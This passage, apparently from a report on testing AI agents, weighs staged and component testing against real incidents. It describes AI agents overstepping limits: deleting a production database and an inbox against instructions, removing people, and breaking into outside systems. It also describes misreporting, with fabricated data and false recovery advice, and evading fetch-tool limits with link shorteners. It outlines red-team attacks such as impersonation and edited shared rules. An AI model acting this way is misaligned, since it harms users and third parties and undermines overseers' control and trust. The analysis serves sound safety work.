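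The office assistant may have this problem too. If its chat window loads images from any address, all 16 configurations with access to mail can leak it, not just the 12 that also have web access or unsupervised sending.

### Replit: a development agent with access to live data

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a live production database after Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, had told it not to change any code. The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) reports that the agent also fabricated data to cover up the error. According to Fortune (2025), the agent then told Lemkin that a rollback wouldn't work, but he recovered the data.

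The failure required only an agent for building software and permission to change the live product's database. Lemkin's freeze was text in the prompt, so nothing enforced it. An engineer could have found this with a component test of the permission, which needs no language model. A short script would use the agent's credentials to try to delete a dummy table from the production database.

Testing the complete agent would have been slower at finding the fault, because the agent might have respected the freeze in hundreds of trials. But the script couldn't have revealed that the agent would give wrong advice about recovery. To discover that, engineers would have had to let the agent damage a copy of the data and then ask it what could be restored.

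Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the deletion "should never be possible". The company began separating development and production databases automatically and worked on a planning-only mode. Both measures change the agent's permissions, which supports treating the failure mainly as an access-control error.

### OpenClaw: an inbox larger than the test

Summer Yue, who works on safety and alignment at Meta, tried an OpenClaw agent on a test inbox for weeks before connecting it to her real one in February 2026. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and not to act until she told it to. Fortune (2026) reports that it deleted her entire inbox without asking. Yue sent several messages telling it to stop, then ran to the computer.

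In a post that Willison reproduces, Yue explains that the real inbox was "too huge" and triggered *compaction*, in which the scaffold shortens a context that has grown too long. Compaction removed her original instruction.

Yue had done roughly what supporters of gradual widening recommend, but the test inbox was too small to trigger compaction. Rerunning the same tests after connecting the real inbox wouldn't have helped, because they would still have used the small one. Engineers could have tested with a full-sized copy of the real inbox. More simply, they could have lowered the context limit so that even a small inbox triggered compaction, then checked whether the instruction survived.

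Compaction probably can't explain why the agent ignored the later messages. Either the scaffold didn't deliver them to the model mid-task, or the model received them and carried on. Engineers could check the first possibility by replacing the model with a stub that requests the same harmless action forever. If a stop message doesn't end the loop, the fault is in the scaffold.

A permission rule would have made both faults much less serious. Yue wanted suggestions, so the agent needed only read access. Failing that, software outside the model could have required her approval for each deletion. Compaction couldn't have removed that rule, because the rule wouldn't have been in the context.

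### Agents with real accounts

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave OpenClaw agents email accounts, access to the chat service Discord, persistent memory and an unrestricted command line. The agents ran on isolated virtual machines and used either Claude Opus or Kimi K2.5 as their model. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers tried to break the agents and found at least ten significant security breaches.

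In one case, a researcher who didn't own the agent persuaded it to help write a set of rules for its Discord server. The agent saved a link to the rules in its memory, and the researcher could still edit them. After edits to the rules, the agent removed people from the server and tried to get other agents to shut down. It also shared the link with another agent without being asked.

This failure needed memory, a document that an outsider could edit, and permission to act on other people's accounts. A test on the day the agent saved the link would have found only harmless rules. Al-Tawaha and colleagues' method of freezing the memory wouldn't have kept that result valid, because the document could change while the memory stayed the same. To catch the problem, testers would have had to run the complete agent over several sessions and change the document between them, which is essentially what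 the researcher did.

Some of the other breaches were simpler. One agent gave a non-owner a list of 124 emails and the contents of nine. In another case, an agent rejected an impostor in a shared channel but accepted the same impostor as its owner in a new private channel, then deleted the files that held its memory and settings. Several researchers had tried impersonation without success before somebody found this gap. Nothing outside the model verified the owner's identity, so a reviewer could have found the gap much faster by asking how the software did this.

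An agent also did damage because it lacked a tool for deleting email. A researcher asked it to delete a message. After more pressure, and with the researcher's approval, it reset its local mail setup, which cut its owner off from the agent's mail but left the message on the provider's server. Adding a delete tool might have made this agent safer. The company building the office assistant should therefore test each stage with requests the agent can't yet carry out.

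The wording of a test also mattered. One agent refused to give out a social security number when asked for it directly, but then disclosed it when asked for the whole email. It would have passed a test that asked only the direct question. Another agent refused more than 14 variations of an attack that used fake authority tags and role-play. Shapira and colleagues warn that such resistance doesn't prove an attack is impossible, as the impersonation case showed.

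### When the test causes the failure

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers incidents in which tests reached real websites. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, and bypassed restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. It also used link-shortening services to get around limits in its web-fetching tool. Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact.

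Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) describes one case in more detail. On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and the agent submitted a form suggesting it might have information about a case. The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on October 7, 81 days later.

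Anthropic attributes most of the behaviours in its report to persistence, meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given. The police tip looks more like a mistake in the test's design. The agent had permission to submit forms, its task was to use whatever page came up, and the pages were live. Running the same test on saved copies of the pages could have exposed the problem without involving the police.

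Meta's Rule of Two would have allowed this arrangement because the agent read untrusted pages and could change things on other people's websites, but apparently needed no private data. Willison had objected to this gap in the rule. Least privilege would have been a better guide, because an agent that practises on random pages doesn't need to submit real forms. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that Anthropic has since cut live web access for internal evaluations.

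In the link-shortening cases, the fetch tool's limits were outside the model, where this kind of rule belongs, but they still had a gap that the model could use. A component test of such a tool should therefore include deliberate attempts to get around its limits.

Incidents during cybersecurity evaluations were more serious. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The instructions described the exercise as a simulation without internet access, but the misconfigured test environment was connected to the internet. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner was responsible.

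Before putting any model in the environment, engineers could have run a script there that tried to reach an outside address. This test takes almost no effort and should come first in any staged plan. For the office assistant, the company would check before connecting the model that the simulated mail server can't deliver to outside addresses.

Such a check would have prevented the harm, but engineers would have learned nothing about the model from it. When Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real, Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions. Anthropic thinks this is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs Claude to carry out a cyberattack. But an engineer who fixed only the connection would have missed this behaviour, so both the test environment and the complete agent needed tests.

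### Counting the catches

In the table, "yes" means the position's normal practice would probably have exposed or blocked the failure before it did harm. "Maybe" means the practice would have done so only if the developers had thought of a particular situation or danger. Only the shared-document row comes from *Agents of Chaos*.

| Failure | Simplest test likely to expose it | Check parts and restrict combinations | Test only the complete agent | Retest after every addition | Widen gradually |
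|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Outside mail, private files and image display together | Maybe | Maybe | Maybe | No |
| Replit's database | The database permission alone | Yes | Maybe | Maybe | Yes |
| OpenClaw inbox | Compaction together with a standing instruction | Yes | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Shared document | The complete agent over several sessions | Yes | Yes | No | Maybe |
| False police tip | The complete agent on copies of web pages | Maybe | Maybe | Maybe | Yes |
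| Connected test environment | The environment alone, without a model | Yes | No | No | No |
| **Yes** | | **4** | **1** | **0** | **2** |
| **Yes or maybe** | | **6** | **5** | **3** | **4** |

Some of these judgements are debatable. EchoLeak gets a "no" for gradual widening because employees would have seen nothing wrong, so Copilot could have built up a clean record while the vulnerability remained. The OpenClaw inbox gets a "maybe" because Yue's own trial failed, although another step with read-only access to the real inbox would have been safe.

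Restricting combinations does best in this count, but the count favors it in two ways. A restriction gets credit for blocking a failure even if nobody learns that the agent would have caused it, whereas a test of the complete agent gets credit only if it makes the failure happen. The count also ignores lost usefulness. A rule that required supervision for the agent with the shared document would have required it for nearly every agent in the study, since they all read messages from outsiders, held private mail and could act.

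The ranges also overlap. Testers with enough foresight could have caught five of the six failures by testing complete agents, while restrictions would probably have caught four without such foresight. The count doesn't rank the positions.

### Combinations and ordinary mistakes

At least three of the six failures were ordinary mistakes in controlling access. Replit's development agent could change live data, the agent practising on web pages could submit real forms, and a supposedly isolated test environment had an internet connection. A reviewer with a list of what each system could reach would have had a good chance of finding all three. These failures are a good reason to review access, but only weak evidence that agents need new testing methods.

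EchoLeak and the shared document are better examples of failures of combination, because reading mail, searching files, displaying images and saving a link are each reasonable on their own. The OpenClaw inbox belongs partly in both groups. The agent lost the instruction because of the combination of a large inbox and compaction, but it also had permission to delete mail when its user wanted only suggestions.

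Without the three ordinary mistakes, restrictions would still definitely have caught two failures and complete-agent testing one. Gradual widening would have definitely caught none, because both of its definite catches were ordinary mistakes. This result rests on only three failures, so changing gradual widening's rating for the inbox failure from "maybe" to "yes" would put it level with complete-agent testing.

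Shapira and colleagues make a related distinction between *contingent* failures, which better engineering can probably fix, and *fundamental* ones, which may need a different design. They call prompt injection fundamental because a model receives instructions and data as the same kind of text. A single failure can have both kinds of cause. Checking an account's permanent identity would have stopped the impostor in the private channel, but it wouldn't stop an agent from following instructions in a document its real owner had asked it to read.

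### What incident records leave out

These six failures became public for reasons that have little to do with how common such failures are. Yue's position at Meta made the deleted inbox newsworthy, and Lemkin posted about the Replit incident as it happened. The Stack dismissed that incident as largely a social media storm, since Replit had backups and could restore a project with one click. A similar failure affecting someone less well known would probably have gone unrecorded.

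Anthropic's incidents are public because the company searched for and disclosed them. Its first search of about 141,000 transcripts found three break-ins but missed a set of transcripts that included a fourth. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review 9.2 million of them, and found no other cases of similar or worse severity. Four in 481 million isn't a useful failure rate, because the scan was deliberately broad and most of those runs probably had no route to the internet. A company that never searches will report no incidents, which could make its agents look safer.

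The records can also be wrong. The OECD's entry on Replit, partly written by an AI system, refers to permanent data loss, although Lemkin recovered the data. The AI Incident Database lists Yue's agent as having attempted to delete emails (*Incident 1542*), while Fortune reported that it deleted everything. Microsoft rated EchoLeak's severity at 9.3 out of 10, and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it at 7.5. No attacker is known to have used EchoLeak, so a count of actual losses would leave it out.

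Hindsight makes every test in the table look more obvious than it was. Once Yue had blamed compaction, a test with a small context limit was easy to suggest, but a tester in January would have had to consider dozens of other possible faults. Her explanation may also be incomplete, and a different cause would need a different test. The cybersecurity incidents first looked like a problem with an internet connection, and the later assessment showed that the model's behaviour was a problem too.

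In a fairer comparison, several engineers who didn't know what had gone wrong would write test plans from a description of each agent as it was before the failure. Other people would then run those plans on a reconstruction of the agent. The comparison would also include agents with no known failures, to measure how often each approach raises a false alarm.

The records also leave out failures that tests prevented, because the developer fixes the agent before release and usually tells nobody. Some publications are partial exceptions. Shapira and colleagues describe five cases in which agents resisted, though they didn't document every failed attempt. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that a review found several misconfigured test environments that models had made use of, none of which led to an external compromise.

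This gap probably counts most against retesting after every addition, because retesting is meant to stop bad versions before anyone uses them. Suppose a company adds 50 components in a year, and its repeated tests stop eight harmful versions but miss two. The tests have caught 80% of the harmful versions, but the public record contains only the two failures. A fair evaluation of retesting would require companies to publish what they added, which tests they ran, how many releases those tests stopped, and what went wrong afterwards.
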